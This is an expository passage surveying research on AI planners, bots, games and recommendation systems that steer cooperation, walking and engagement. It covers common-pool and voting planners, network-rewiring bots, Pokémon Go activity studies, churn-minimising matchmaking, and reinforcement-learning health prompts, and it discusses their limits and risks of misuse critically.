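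The planner was not instructed to make earnings equal, but among its games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with higher total earnings tended to be more equal (the correlation between total earnings and inequality was −0.5). Under the proportional rule, games with higher total earnings were less equal. The limit on the pool's size may explain why equal sharing can raise the total. Suppose the pool is full at 200 units and the few players left return 90% of it. Their 180 units grow to 252, and the 52 units above the limit are lost. If the planner readmits people who keep more of what they are offered, some of those lost units become earnings. It can do this safely only when the pool is full.

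### A rule that people could understand

A trained network is hard to explain to the people it governs. Koster and colleagues therefore tried to copy what seemed to be the planner's main idea in a single formula. They kept the simple rule but let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k

Of the many values of k tried on the simulated players, k = 22 produced the highest total earnings. With an exponent this large, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. At R = 150, w is about 0.002, and a player who returned nothing in the last round is offered less than 0.1 units. The game required players to keep any offer below one unit, so this player is effectively excluded. At R = 180, w is about 0.1 and the same player is offered 4.4 units. At R = 195, w is about 0.57 and the offer rises to 28 units, enough for the player to participate fully again. A smaller exponent would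 have brought players back sooner, but with offers too small to be of much use.

In Experiment 2, the formula and the planner both produced higher total earnings than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the two. Earnings were more equal under the formula. Simulations had predicted this outcome well, even though the simulated players were not trained on any games that used the formula.

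Koster and colleagues then retrained both the simulated players and the planner on a larger set of 990 games, including games played under the first planner and the formula. In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under the new planner and 80 under the formula. The new planner produced higher total earnings, by a margin the paper describes as slight, and the formula again produced more equal earnings.

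Each player rated only the planner they had just faced. Players under the formula rated it as fairer and easier to understand than players under the trained planner rated theirs, even though the formula earned them slightly less. They also thought it did more to encourage cooperation and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being understandable, because the two groups read different kinds of description. Players under the formula read a plain explanation that everyone would get some flowers when the field (the pool) was full, and that more would go to those who had returned the most when it was sparse. Players under the trained planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a description the researchers had deliberately kept vague. The formula also shared money more equally, which may be why it seemed fairer.

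Researchers could separate these explanations by giving players a useful description of the trained planner, or a vague one of the formula. Even without that test, a city choosing between the two would have good reason to pick the formula, because the city would lose little money and the stallholders could check each month's payment themselves. Koster and colleagues similarly conclude that machine learning can help human policymakers find good rules without replacing them.

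### Whether the effect lasts

People may cooperate at first only because they haven't yet learned how to exploit a rule. Experiment 4 tested this by having 80 groups play three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Half the groups faced the retrained planner. The other half faced the proportional rule and read in extra instructions that the pool would last if everyone kept no more than 29% of each offer.

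Total earnings were higher under the planner in all three games, and rose from the first game to the third. Under the proportional rule, they fell despite the advice. Experience made the planner more effective, at least within a single session.

Nudges in a similar setting have had shorter-lived effects. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) tested default levels of extraction from a common pool. People took more than a control group when the default was high and less when it was low, but both effects faded, and the helpful effect of the low default faded faster. This may be because a default leaves the payoffs unchanged, so people can drift back to what they would have done anyway, whereas a planner changes what they earn by doing it. The two experiments used different games, however, so this is only a likely explanation.

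### A planner that campaigns for votes

The same research group had earlier trained a planner to win votes rather than to maximise total earnings (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*). In that game, one player received 10 coins each round and the other three each received the same amount, which ranged from 2 to 10 coins across groups. Players could put coins into a public fund, which grew by 60%, and the planner then divided the fund among the players.

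Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each of the other three players contributes all of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. A strict egalitarian rule pays everyone 4.4. A libertarian rule pays people 1.6 times what they contributed, so the rich player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. A liberal egalitarian rule pays according to the fraction of their own coins that people contributed, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others get about 5 each. Under this last rule, the rich player loses about half of their contribution and has little reason to contribute again, although the fund depends heavily on their coins.

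People played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted on which to play again. To train the planner, the researchers needed simulated voters as well as simulated players. In pilot games, votes had followed payouts relative to a player's allotment of coins, so the researchers used that ratio to predict each vote. In their formula, an extra coin paid to someone allotted 2 coins a round counted five times as much as one paid to someone allotted 10.

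The planner's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule, with 47.4% of the vote.

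The planner also beat human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players chose the planner over these referees 62.4% of the time. The referees had paid too little to poorer players who gave generously, and their payouts depended less on what people contributed. However, they had much less training than the planner.

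These players had no description of the planner's rule and learned it by playing. But Koster and colleagues made the rule easier to interpret by giving the planner no memory of earlier rounds, so a simple chart can show how it divides any set of contributions. Their later pool planner had a memory, which is one reason they needed a separate formula to explain it.

### Rational players and simulated taxpayers

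Recording thousands of human games is expensive, so a planner can instead be trained against simulated players that learn to earn as much as they can. Koster and colleagues tested this in the voting game with a second planner that differed only in learning from these "rational" players. When 736 people played under both planners, 57.2% voted for the one trained on imitations of human play.

The planner trained on rational players had learned to pay most of the fund to the three poorer players, which should have been popular. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players suffered too. When everyone started with the same number of coins, people showed no preference between the two planners. Rational players may therefore be an adequate substitute for people in some games, but a designer would need human data to find out which ones.

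*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to design a whole tax system by reinforcement learning. In its simulated economy, four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise their own well-being, which rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. In one version, the planner's objective was economic output multiplied by a measure of equality.

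The planner and the workers were learning at the same time, and the planner's score swung widely early in training. If high taxes arrived before the workers had learned to earn a living, they could learn that work was never worthwhile and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced a penalty for working and then taxes. They also exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise, so that the workers could respond sensibly to many schedules.

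With four workers, the planner's taxes scored at least 12% higher on output times equality than taxes set by an established formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten workers, the gain was 8.6%. The planner did well even though the workers learned to reduce their tax bills by moving income between years. Taxes also affected workers who didn't pay them. When the planner raised the rate on a bracket that only the most skilled builder reached, that builder bought less wood and stone, prices dropped, and the two least skilled workers earned less. Saez's formula treats each person's response as independent, so it doesn't account for this effect.

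Zheng and colleagues chose rational workers partly because taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, which gives people a reason and the time to learn. This argument is fair, and the failure of rational players in a short game for small sums doesn't refute it. But little human evidence supports it. An earlier version of the work included human volunteers, and Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal". Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real-world use. The AI Economist is much weaker evidence about steering people than the pool and voting experiments.

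### From four players to a population

Imitations of real players can fail too, because a new rule, like a new reward schedule, may put people in situations the old records don't cover. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom built the pool and voting planners, add that networks trained on past behaviour can miss sudden shifts across a whole group. For example, few people buy a telephone while hardly anyone has one, but later almost everyone buys one. Records from the early years would be a poor guide to later behaviour.

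Researchers usually address this by repeating the cycle. They test the planner on people, add the new games to the records, retrain the simulated players and train the planner again, as Koster and colleagues did before their third experiment. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a version that began with a random rule and improved it using only people's votes. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by humans. The drawback is that people have to live under the early, bad rules, which matters little in a half-hour game but would matter in a benefits system.

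In real groups, people who understand a trained planner may also find ways to exploit it, and those who know that their behaviour will influence the next version may act strategically now to get a better rule later. Tacchetti and colleagues say that neither the training process nor the finished rule is guaranteed to prevent this. Players in the pool experiments had little opportunity to try, because they were strangers who couldn't talk to one another.

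That silence also limits what we can learn from the experiments about the planner's value. Earlier research, which Koster and colleagues review, found that groups often sustain cooperation by talking, making agreements or voting to exclude people who take without giving. The planner succeeded where none of this was possible, and nobody tested it against a group that could organise itself, as stallholders who meet every morning surely would.

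All the human tests of these planners used groups of four. Under the equal rule, a player who returned one unit got 0.35 back. In a group of 1,000, that player would get back only 0.0014, so players would be more tempted to leave the work to others and a planner would have more to correct. The planner would also need a record of what each of the 1,000 had contributed. A tax office or an online platform might have such records, but a city that wants people to keep a square clean would not.

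Somebody also has to choose the objective. The pool planner's objective gave each coin equal weight, whoever received it, and the retrained version raised total earnings but made them somewhat less equal. An operator who cared more about equality would have preferred the formula. Training on votes gives participants part of the choice, but the researchers still decided whose votes to collect and how to count them. Simple majority voting can favour three poorer players over one richer one. Predicting votes during training also doesn't replace a group's approval of the planner itself. Koster and colleagues (2022) explicitly reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt any rule that the method finds.

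As in the trust game, the same training method could serve a selfish objective. A video platform that shares advertising revenue with its creators could train a planner to maximise the platform's own profit, and the planner might learn to stop paying creators for a few weeks and then win them back with one generous payment. The creators would see much the same pattern of payments as players saw under the pool planner. They could check their payments if the platform published a formula, but if it published only a statement of its aims, as the researchers did for their trained planner, they would have to trust that the statement was true.

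## Social ties and automated participants

An operator can also change what a group does by changing who deals with whom, without changing any payment rule. Suppose six stallholders in the quieter square can help their neighbours set up each morning. Helping a neighbour takes effort worth €5 and gives that neighbour a benefit worth €10. Each stallholder has two neighbours and helps either all their neighbours or none. Three of the six help.

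If the city places the stalls in a circle, with helpers and non-helpers alternating, every helper spends €10 and gets nothing back. If it puts the three helpers together in one corner and the three non-helpers in another, each helper spends €10 and gets €20 back.

| Layout | Each helper's gain | Each non-helper's gain | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating circle | −€10 | €20 | €30 |
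| Two separate corners | €10 | €0 | €30 |

Now suppose that stallholders copy any neighbour who did better than they did. In the circle, all three helpers stop the next morning and the total falls to zero. In the separate corners, everyone's neighbours behave as they do, so the helpers carry on and the non-helpers never start. A helper in the first corner could still save €10 on any morning by doing nothing, so grouping works only if people respond to what their neighbours do as well as to their own costs.

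### Bots that suggested whom to drop

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested this with 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defect, paying nothing. Players began with an average of about four human neighbours. After each round, about six of the 120 possible pairs could change their tie. One member of each pair decided whether to make or break it, knowing whether the other had just cooperated or defected.

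In 48 of the groups, every player also had a tie to one bot, an automated participant that looked like any other neighbour. Some of these bots offered their human neighbour an extra chance to make or break a tie with another person, and the neighbour could decline. The bots that made offers always cooperated and differed only in which ties they offered to change. Each row of the table covers eight groups.

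| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The rise from 60.4% to 79.4% therefore comes from eight of the 64 groups. Those eight happened to start lowest, which makes the rise look larger, but they also finished highest.

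Defectors could also accept offers of new ties to cooperators, and each one who did gave a cooperator another free rider to support. Cutting ties to defectors helped cooperators, who gathered together and gradually came to earn more than defectors.

In two sets of groups, bots tried to lead by example, but cooperation declined much as it did without bots. In one set, the bots always cooperated but never offered to change ties. In the other, they played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the human neighbour's previous choice. Tit-for-tat may have failed partly because a player with five neighbours pays 25 cents to cooperate and gets only 10 cents back from the bot in the next round.

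Shirado and Christakis then tried a single bot with five ties in eight further groups. The bot dropped neighbours who defected and formed ties with cooperators. It offered those cooperators the chance to drop any defecting neighbour and, once they had none left, to form a tie with another cooperator. Cooperation improved significantly compared with groups without bots. In later rounds, the bot mostly offered cooperators new ties. The same kind of offer had failed when 16 bots made it to everyone from the start. It seems to help only after cooperators have dropped their defecting neighbours.

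### A planner that kept defectors in contact

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues gave the job to a social planner outside the game. The prices and group size were the same, but games lasted 15 rounds. After each round, the planner saw every tie and every player's latest choice, and recommended ties to make or break, which players could refuse to do.

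McKee and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning with simulated players, which they had fitted to records of people playing without the trained planner. Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had, how many of those cooperated and a disposition that varied between players. The planner was rewarded for a combination of the players' earnings and the quality of the recommendations.

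The 208 people in 13 groups with the trained planner finished at 77.7% cooperation, compared with 42.8% in groups whose ties never changed. Fixed ties are a weak comparison because groups that received random recommendations finished at 57.0%, and groups under a rule that separated cooperators from defectors finished at 61.2%. The planner still beat the better of these alternatives by a large margin, 16.5 percentage points.

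The separation rule was modelled on Shirado and Christakis's bots, but here it only slowed the decline in cooperation. These games were shorter and lacked the bots that gave every player in the original experiment a neighbour who always cooperated. The original rise to 79.4% may have depended on either of these details.

The trained planner almost always recommended ties between cooperators and recommended that defectors cut their ties with one another. Early in the game it also recommended many ties between defectors and cooperators, but later it more often recommended cutting them. This produced a well-connected core made up almost entirely of cooperators. Defectors were mostly at the edge, with a few neighbours who were nearly all cooperators.

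This arrangement avoids the weakness of the two separate corners in the market. Defectors still meet cooperators they might copy, but each defector can take from only a few. Defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators, so the arrangement did not work by making defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform probably contributed, but they did not test either explanation.

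The researchers tested whether the pattern they had identified was enough to explain the planner's success by writing a simple rule that used only the players' latest choices and the round number. For instance, the probability that the rule recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In a test with 224 people in 14 groups, the rule did about as well as the trained planner. As with the formula for the common pool, a city could publish this rule and use it instead of the trained planner.

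Tests with two other planners ruled out the simpler explanation that people cooperate more when they have more neighbours. One planner matched the trained planner's number of ties but ignored how players behaved, and the other created as many ties as it could. Cooperation fell under both, and fell steeply under the second.

In all these games, dropping a neighbour carried no penalty, whereas a stallholder might refuse to drop a cousin. These systems, like the pool planner, need a record of how each person behaved. The planner's design could in principle handle networks far larger than 16 people, but McKee and colleagues did not test it on larger human groups.

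### How many bots, and how strongly they should act

An operator that uses bots must also decide how many to add and how differently the bots should treat cooperators and defectors. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) addresses both questions using mathematics and simulations, without human participants. In its main model, bots occupy random positions in a network with fixed ties, and simulated people tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

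Suppose the bots reward cooperators as a cooperating neighbour would and give defectors nothing. Cooperation then prevails more than half the time in the long run if the bots' share of the network exceeds

p* = (k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of neighbours each person has, c is the cost of helping one neighbour and b is the benefit to that neighbour. In the human experiments, c/b was 0.5. At that ratio, if each person has four neighbours, the bots must make up more than a third of the network. If the bots doubled the difference between what they give cooperators and what they give defectors, the required share would fall to two ninths.

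Even bots that give nothing to anyone can help cooperation by taking up places where cooperators and defectors would otherwise meet. In this example, they would have to fill more than two thirds of the network to do so. But too many bots leave people with so few human neighbours that cooperation can't spread. In the paper's main simulations, cooperation peaked when bots made up about 40% to 50% of the network.

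The theory only roughly fits the failure of tit-for-tat in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, where bots made up less than a fifth of a typical player's neighbours, because the theory assumes that players can't change their ties, and these players could. The experiment also showed that one bot among 16 people could improve cooperation by rearranging ties. That takes far fewer bots than the theory's approach, which would mean filling nearly half a market with them and would be expensive and hard to justify.

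Fu and colleagues largely leave where to place bots to future work. They ran some simulations in which large language models controlled the bots, including some with bots at the best-connected positions. These again showed a minimum and an ideal number of bots, but the people were still simulated.

### One intervention, several norms

Bots can also push a population towards a norm that nobody intended. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) shows this in a mathematical model of the ultimatum game, again with no human data. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, they split it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Each simulated person has a share they offer and a smallest share they will accept. They copy those who earn more and occasionally try something new. Without bots, and without knowing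 what others have accepted before, they drift towards offering nothing and accepting anything.

The bots reward fairness in two ways. They are more likely to accept higher offers, and they try to guess each person's minimum and offer exactly that, so people who demand more get more. Suppose a tenth of a person's games are with bots, and the bots accept an offer of 20% about one time in 20, an offer of 25% half the time and an offer of 30% about 19 times in 20. Cimpeanu and Stewart's equations then allow three stable norms:

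| Outcome | Share people offer | Smallest share they accept | Deals between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bots succeed | about 26% | about 26% | go through |
| The bots fail | 0% | 0% | go through, but one side gets everything |
| Unintended | about 31% | 50% | always fail |

In the third case, people offer 31%, which bots accept, and receive half the money from bots, but they refuse every offer from one another. The norm persists because no one gains by changing their behaviour slightly. Someone who offered 32% would give more to bots, and people would still refuse. Someone willing to accept 49% would get less from bots and still refuse the 31% that other people offer.

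Which norm takes hold depends on how people behaved when the bots arrived. In simulations with the same share of bots, Cimpeanu and Stewart found that each of the three outcomes followed from a substantial range of starting habits. A city could therefore use identical bots in two markets and get good results in one but halt trade in the other. In the model, the unintended norm disappears if the bots' acceptance rate reaches one half only at an offer of 50%. The population can then settle on equal splits, but it can still settle on offering nothing.

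The bots' role also matters. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled a version of the game in which some players always propose and others always respond. Bots that refused unfair offers spread fairness more effectively than bots that made generous ones. Generosity gives human responders no reason to become stricter, because those who accept anything receive the same generous offers. But when simulated people almost always copied whoever earned more, establishing fairness among 100 human proposers and 100 human responders took about 58 strict bots.

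### Whether people knew about the bots

Most of Shirado and Christakis's participants did not know that any of their neighbours were bots. In eight groups, however, the researchers identified the bots and marked the offers that came from them. These bots, which offered to cut ties with defectors, remained effective. Eight groups are too few to rule out a modest loss of effectiveness, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the single bot.

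The result is plausible because the offers did not depend on secrecy. A player could see that a neighbour had defected, which was a reason to drop that neighbour no matter who suggested it. A schedule that hides rewards would be more likely to fail once people knew about it, because they could start checking the other option.

McKee and colleagues' participants gave informed consent to the study and knew they could refuse recommendations. The main article does not make clear whether they knew that the recommendations came from an AI system.

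Cimpeanu and Stewart also modelled what happens when people recognise a bot and change their offers or demands. Honest bots did better when people responded favourably to them, and sometimes when honesty helped the bots judge what people would accept. But in a second game, about exchanging favours, honesty usually made it harder for bots to find a strategy that encouraged cooperation. These results depend on assumed reactions, so we can't use them to predict how the stallholders would respond. They do show that some operators would have a practical reason to hide their bots, whether or not they have a moral duty to disclose them.

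## Games and other engaging activities

The city could use the game to thin out the crowded square without a payment rule or any control over who meets whom. People come because they want to play, and walking to the new spot is part of playing. Many enjoyable activities produce behaviour this way. Someone sets out to catch a rare creature and walks three kilometres, or means to finish one more level and stays up an hour later than planned. An operator who decides where the creature appears or where the level ends therefore has some control over how far people walk or how late they stay up.

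### What the parts of a game do

Suppose the city's game places virtual lanterns at real locations around town, and players collect them on their phones. A goal, such as collecting a set of ten lanterns, mostly affects where people go. A player who has nine will walk to the tenth, even if they would not otherwise visit that place. Points record progress and can unlock new parts of the game, which costs the operator almost nothing.

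A streak affects how often people return to a game. It counts how many days in a row someone has played and goes back to zero after a missed day. A player who misses a day loses very little on day 2, but on day 60 loses a count built up over two months. The player's reason to return therefore grows even if the game has become less fun.

Uncertain rewards and rivalry tend to keep people playing for longer. If some of a game's lanterns contain a prize, the next one might too, and the operator can time the prizes like the rewards in the two-option task. Rivalry gives players a reason to open the app, because they can lose first place while they sleep. Friends also draw players back, since a player whose friends meet at the fountain at eight will probably join them.

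### Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go, which came out in July 2016, combines most of these parts. Players search real places for cartoon creatures that appear on their phone screens. After about two hours of walking, they can join a team and compete for "gyms", virtual arenas at real locations.

*Gotta catch'em all! Pokémon GO and physical activity among young adults* (Howe, Suharlim and colleagues, 2016) measured how much the game made people walk. The researchers recruited 1,182 American iPhone owners aged 18 to 35, of whom 560 played, and collected screenshots of the step counts their phones had recorded automatically.

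| Period | Players' average daily steps | Change from before the game |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before installing | 4,256 | |
| Week 1 | 5,123 | +867 |
| Week 2 | 4,994 | +738 |
| Week 3 | 4,693 | +437 |
| Week 4 | 4,499 | +243 |
| Week 5 | 4,108 | −148 |
| Week 6 | 3,985 | −271 |

After adjusting for changes among non-players, Howe and colleagues estimated that players took 955 extra steps a day in the first week, or about 11 minutes of walking. By week 6 the estimate was 130 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −593 to 853. That interval is too wide to rule out a lasting benefit, but the players' average had fallen below its starting point. The first week's figure may also be too high, because the phones counted steps only when people carried them, and people have to carry a phone to play. The study also left out anyone who had downloaded the game but barely played it.

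In *Influence of Pokémon Go on Physical Activity* (2016), Althoff, White and Horvitz used step counts from Microsoft's fitness wristband and identified players by their web searches. They counted searches that suggested someone was playing, such as how to evolve a particular creature, but excluded searches for news about the game, such as a robbery linked to it. The 792 players with usable records walked 192 more steps a day in the 30 days after their first such search than before it, while a comparison group walked 50 fewer. The 50 keenest players, who had made at least ten of these searches, walked 1,473 more steps a day. Those 50 had in effect selected themselves by taking to the game, so their result is a poor guide to its effect on other people.

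In this study too, activity declined after three or four weeks, although the most enthusiastic players stayed above their original level. Althoff and colleagues estimated that the game led Americans to walk an extra 144 billion steps within 30 days. They multiplied 192 extra steps a day by 30 days and 25 million players, which assumes that all those players responded like the few hundred wristband owners in the study, nearly all of whom were men.

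A 2021 review, *Effects of Pokémon GO on Physical Activity and Psychological and Social Outcomes*, found that 19 of 27 studies reported a positive effect on activity. So the game probably got people walking, at least for a few weeks. It also reached less active people, whom health apps tend to miss. In Althoff and colleagues' data, Pokémon Go players were less active than the average wristband owner when they started, while users of four leading health apps were more active. But the share of players who averaged 8,000 steps a day, roughly the official guideline, hardly changed (22.0% before and 21.9% after).

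The fading makes sense if people walked only because the game required it. Gabbiadini, Sagioglou and Greitemeyer (2018), in *Original dataset used in the article*, surveyed 981 people and concluded that the extra activity came from the exercise that playing demands, and that adopting the app did not reliably change people's habits in general. A three-week effect is long enough for a city with an overcrowded festival weekend, but a city with a square that is crowded all year would have to keep inventing new games.

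A game's operator may care more about where players go than how far they walk. Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go, let businesses pay to become sponsored locations in the game, at a price that depended on how many players visited. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) treats this as paid steering of footfall, with players' visits as the product. A player who walks to a restaurant to use its in-game gym can still leave without buying anything, so the sponsor has bought only the visit. A city that wanted to thin out a crowd would also only need to influence where players go.

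Most of this effect came from the game's design rather than from a learning system. Designers put attractions on a map, and players went to them because collecting and competing were fun. Players in the same place saw much the same creatures. A learning system could go further by detecting which attractions draw which people and moving the attractions accordingly.

### Matching opponents so that fewer players quit

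Learning systems have a clearer role in choosing opponents. Online games usually pair players of similar skill, on the theory that people enjoy a fair contest. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), a paper written partly at the games company Electronic Arts, instead proposes pairing players so that as few as possible stop playing.

Their algorithm first uses skill ratings to estimate each possible pair's chances of a win, a loss or a draw. A second model predicts how likely each player would be to quit after each result, given that player's recent record. Weighting these risks by the chance of each result gives one number for the pair:

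risk(i, j) = Σ P(o) × [c_i(o) + c_j(o)]

Here o is a possible result of the match, P(o) is its probability, and c_i(o) and c_j(o) are the two players' chances of quitting after it. The algorithm then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total risk. Standard methods can find this set without checking every possible one, and a pool of 100 players has far too many to check.

Suppose there are four players. Ana and Ben are strong and have each just lost twice, while Carla and Dev are weaker and have each just won twice. In this example, a strong player always beats a weak one, equal players each have a 50% chance, and nobody draws. Chen and colleagues report that about 2.7% of players of a popular Electronic Arts game stopped for at least a week after two losses then a win, 5.1% after three losses, 3.7% after three wins, and 4.9% after two wins then a loss.

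| Pairs | Risk in first match | Risk in second match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Carla–Dev | 7.8% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Ana–Carla and Ben–Dev | 7.6% | 7.6% | 15.2% |
| Ana–Dev and Ben–Carla | 7.6% | 7.6% | 15.2% |

The fair matches in the first row are the worst choice for keeping players. In a thousand such groups, about 164 players would quit after fair matches and 152 after unfair ones. The algorithm therefore gives Ana and Ben easy wins and gives Carla and Dev matches they can't win, though Carla sees only that her opponent was better. Winning instead of losing lowers Ana's risk of quitting by 2.4 percentage points, while losing instead of winning raises Carla's by only 1.2.

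The example assumes that wins and losses caused the differences in how often players quit. But people who lose three times in a row may also differ from other players in skill or commitment. If so, an arranged win would keep fewer of them playing than you would expect from the averages.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when fair matches would keep the most players. If quitting depends only on the next result, and fair matches produce more draws, then fair matching is the best policy when two draws drive away fewer players than a win and a loss, and the worst when they drive away more. In the game they studied, however, about 20% of matches were draws almost regardless of the gap in skill. Fair matching would not have produced many more draws, so this argument gives little reason for or against it.

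They tested the algorithm in simulation, using records of 36.9 million matches by 1.68 million players. With pools of 200 to 500 players, it kept on average 0.7% more of them playing within the next eight hours than skill-based matching did. With 100 players, it kept about 1.2% fewer. The paper's figure of a 15% gain over 20 matches was calculated by compounding the 0.7% advantage, not observed. The same model predicted quitting for the algorithm and determined which simulated players quit, so even the 0.7% is a best case.

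Chen and colleagues note that the same method could instead maximise playing time or spending, and could also pair strangers on a social network or tutors with students.

### Adjusting the difficulty

Players may quit a single-player game because it is too hard or too easy, so many games adjust their difficulty during play. Designers traditionally wrote rules for this, such as making a level easier when a player seems frustrated. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) criticises such rules because they lack a measurable objective, so a designer can't work out how strongly to intervene. It treats the adjustment as an optimisation problem, with engagement as the quantity to maximise.

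Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarises a 2019 patent held by Electronic Arts that describes one way to make the adjustment. Many games build their levels from a "seed", a number that determines their details. The patented system compares a player's progress with the expected progress, then picks a seed that makes the level easier or harder. Suppose most players finish level 12 in four attempts and one player has failed nine times. On the tenth attempt, the game could load a version with fewer obstacles. If the player then won, they would probably take it as a sign of improvement and keep playing.

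The right difficulty for a game depends on what the company wants. In a free game that sells extra lives, a hard level can drive players away or lead them to pay, so a system that maximises playing time may choose a different difficulty from one that maximises revenue. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, call difficulty one of the most significant levers game companies have, and study both outcomes in field experiments.

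Difficulty can be adjusted outside games too. In *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018) describe a phone app that uses machine learning to set each person's daily walking target. They wanted an alternative to fixed targets because these can discourage people and leave them walking no more than before, or even less.

### Drivers and one more trip

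Ride-hailing companies have applied game design to work. In 2017 Noam Scheiber reported in *The New York Times* that Uber drivers who tried to log off could see a message showing how close they were to earning a round sum. The app also offered drivers their next fare before the current trip had ended, which took away a natural moment to stop.

Bonuses for a set number of trips work in a similar way, but with real money. Suppose a driver earns €5 a trip, plus €50 for completing 20 trips over a weekend. She has done 18 by her usual finishing time. Two more trips would bring in €60, or €30 each, so she keeps driving. If the company had set the threshold at 18, she would have gone home with the bonus. A company that knew when each driver usually stopped could set each threshold just beyond that point.

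Algorithms now also set drivers' pay for individual trips. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Reuben Binns and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers from before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Afterwards, pay was lower and harder to predict, and drivers spent more time waiting for work. Unpredictable pay resembles the uncertain rewards in a game, and it might keep some drivers on the road in the hope of a good fare. The study doesn't show that it does, or that Uber intended it to. Drivers whose pay has fallen may also work longer because they need the money.

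### Suggestions that learn when to arrive

Health researchers have tested learning systems that try to change what people do away from the screen. HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, has been through four trials since 2015. In the first, 44 adults used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, at times the users had chosen, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or sent nothing. This let researchers compare the half-hours after a suggestion with the half-hours after none.

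People took an average of 253 steps in a half-hour without a suggestion. A suggestion added 167 steps at the start of the trial, but an average of only 35 over the full six weeks (p = 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance). Suggestions to go for a walk added 271 steps at first and an average of 59 over the six weeks. Suggestions to break up a period of sitting had no detectable effect.

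The researchers used these results to design a version that learns. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this version keeps a statistical model of how each person's response depends on the circumstances, and that the higher the estimated probability that a suggestion will help, the more likely the system is to send one. It still leaves some of the decision to chance, so it keeps learning about moments when a suggestion seems unlikely to help. *Did we personalize?* (2023) explains that the circumstances include location, temperature and recent steps. The system scores each decision by the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. On that scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a few very long walks can't dominate what the system learns.

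A bad guess does more harm here than in a laboratory task. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that too many suggestions burden people, who then get used to them or stop using the app. The system therefore can't experiment freely on its users. The trials are also small, with 59, 60 and 79 participants in the three that followed the first.

Xu and colleagues therefore built simulated participants for testing new algorithms. They trained a model on data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers and received no suggestions, then on data from earlier HeartSteps trials, and finally adjusted it to match the group expected in the next trial. The adjustment matters because groups walk at different times. Heart patients in Seattle walked most in the middle of the day, while a later group in Southern California walked most in the morning and late afternoon. A system trained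 only on the first group could have learned the wrong times for the second. The simulated participants reproduced differences between people better than simpler simulators did, but Xu and colleagues have left the more important test, using them to design an upcoming trial, for future work.

### A test on thousands of people

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Google, with 13,463 users of its Fitbit activity trackers. The trial used motivational messages rather than a game. One group received no messages from the trial, and the other three received one a day from the same library of about 155. The system chose each message and whether to send it in the morning or the afternoon. It chose at random for one group, by a fixed rule based on an opening survey for another, and by reinforcement learning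 for the third, with each person's change in steps over the next 24 hours as the reward.

| Comparison with no messages | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 78 | 63 |
| Messages chosen by survey | 58 | 75 |
| Messages chosen by reinforcement learning | 296 | 210 |

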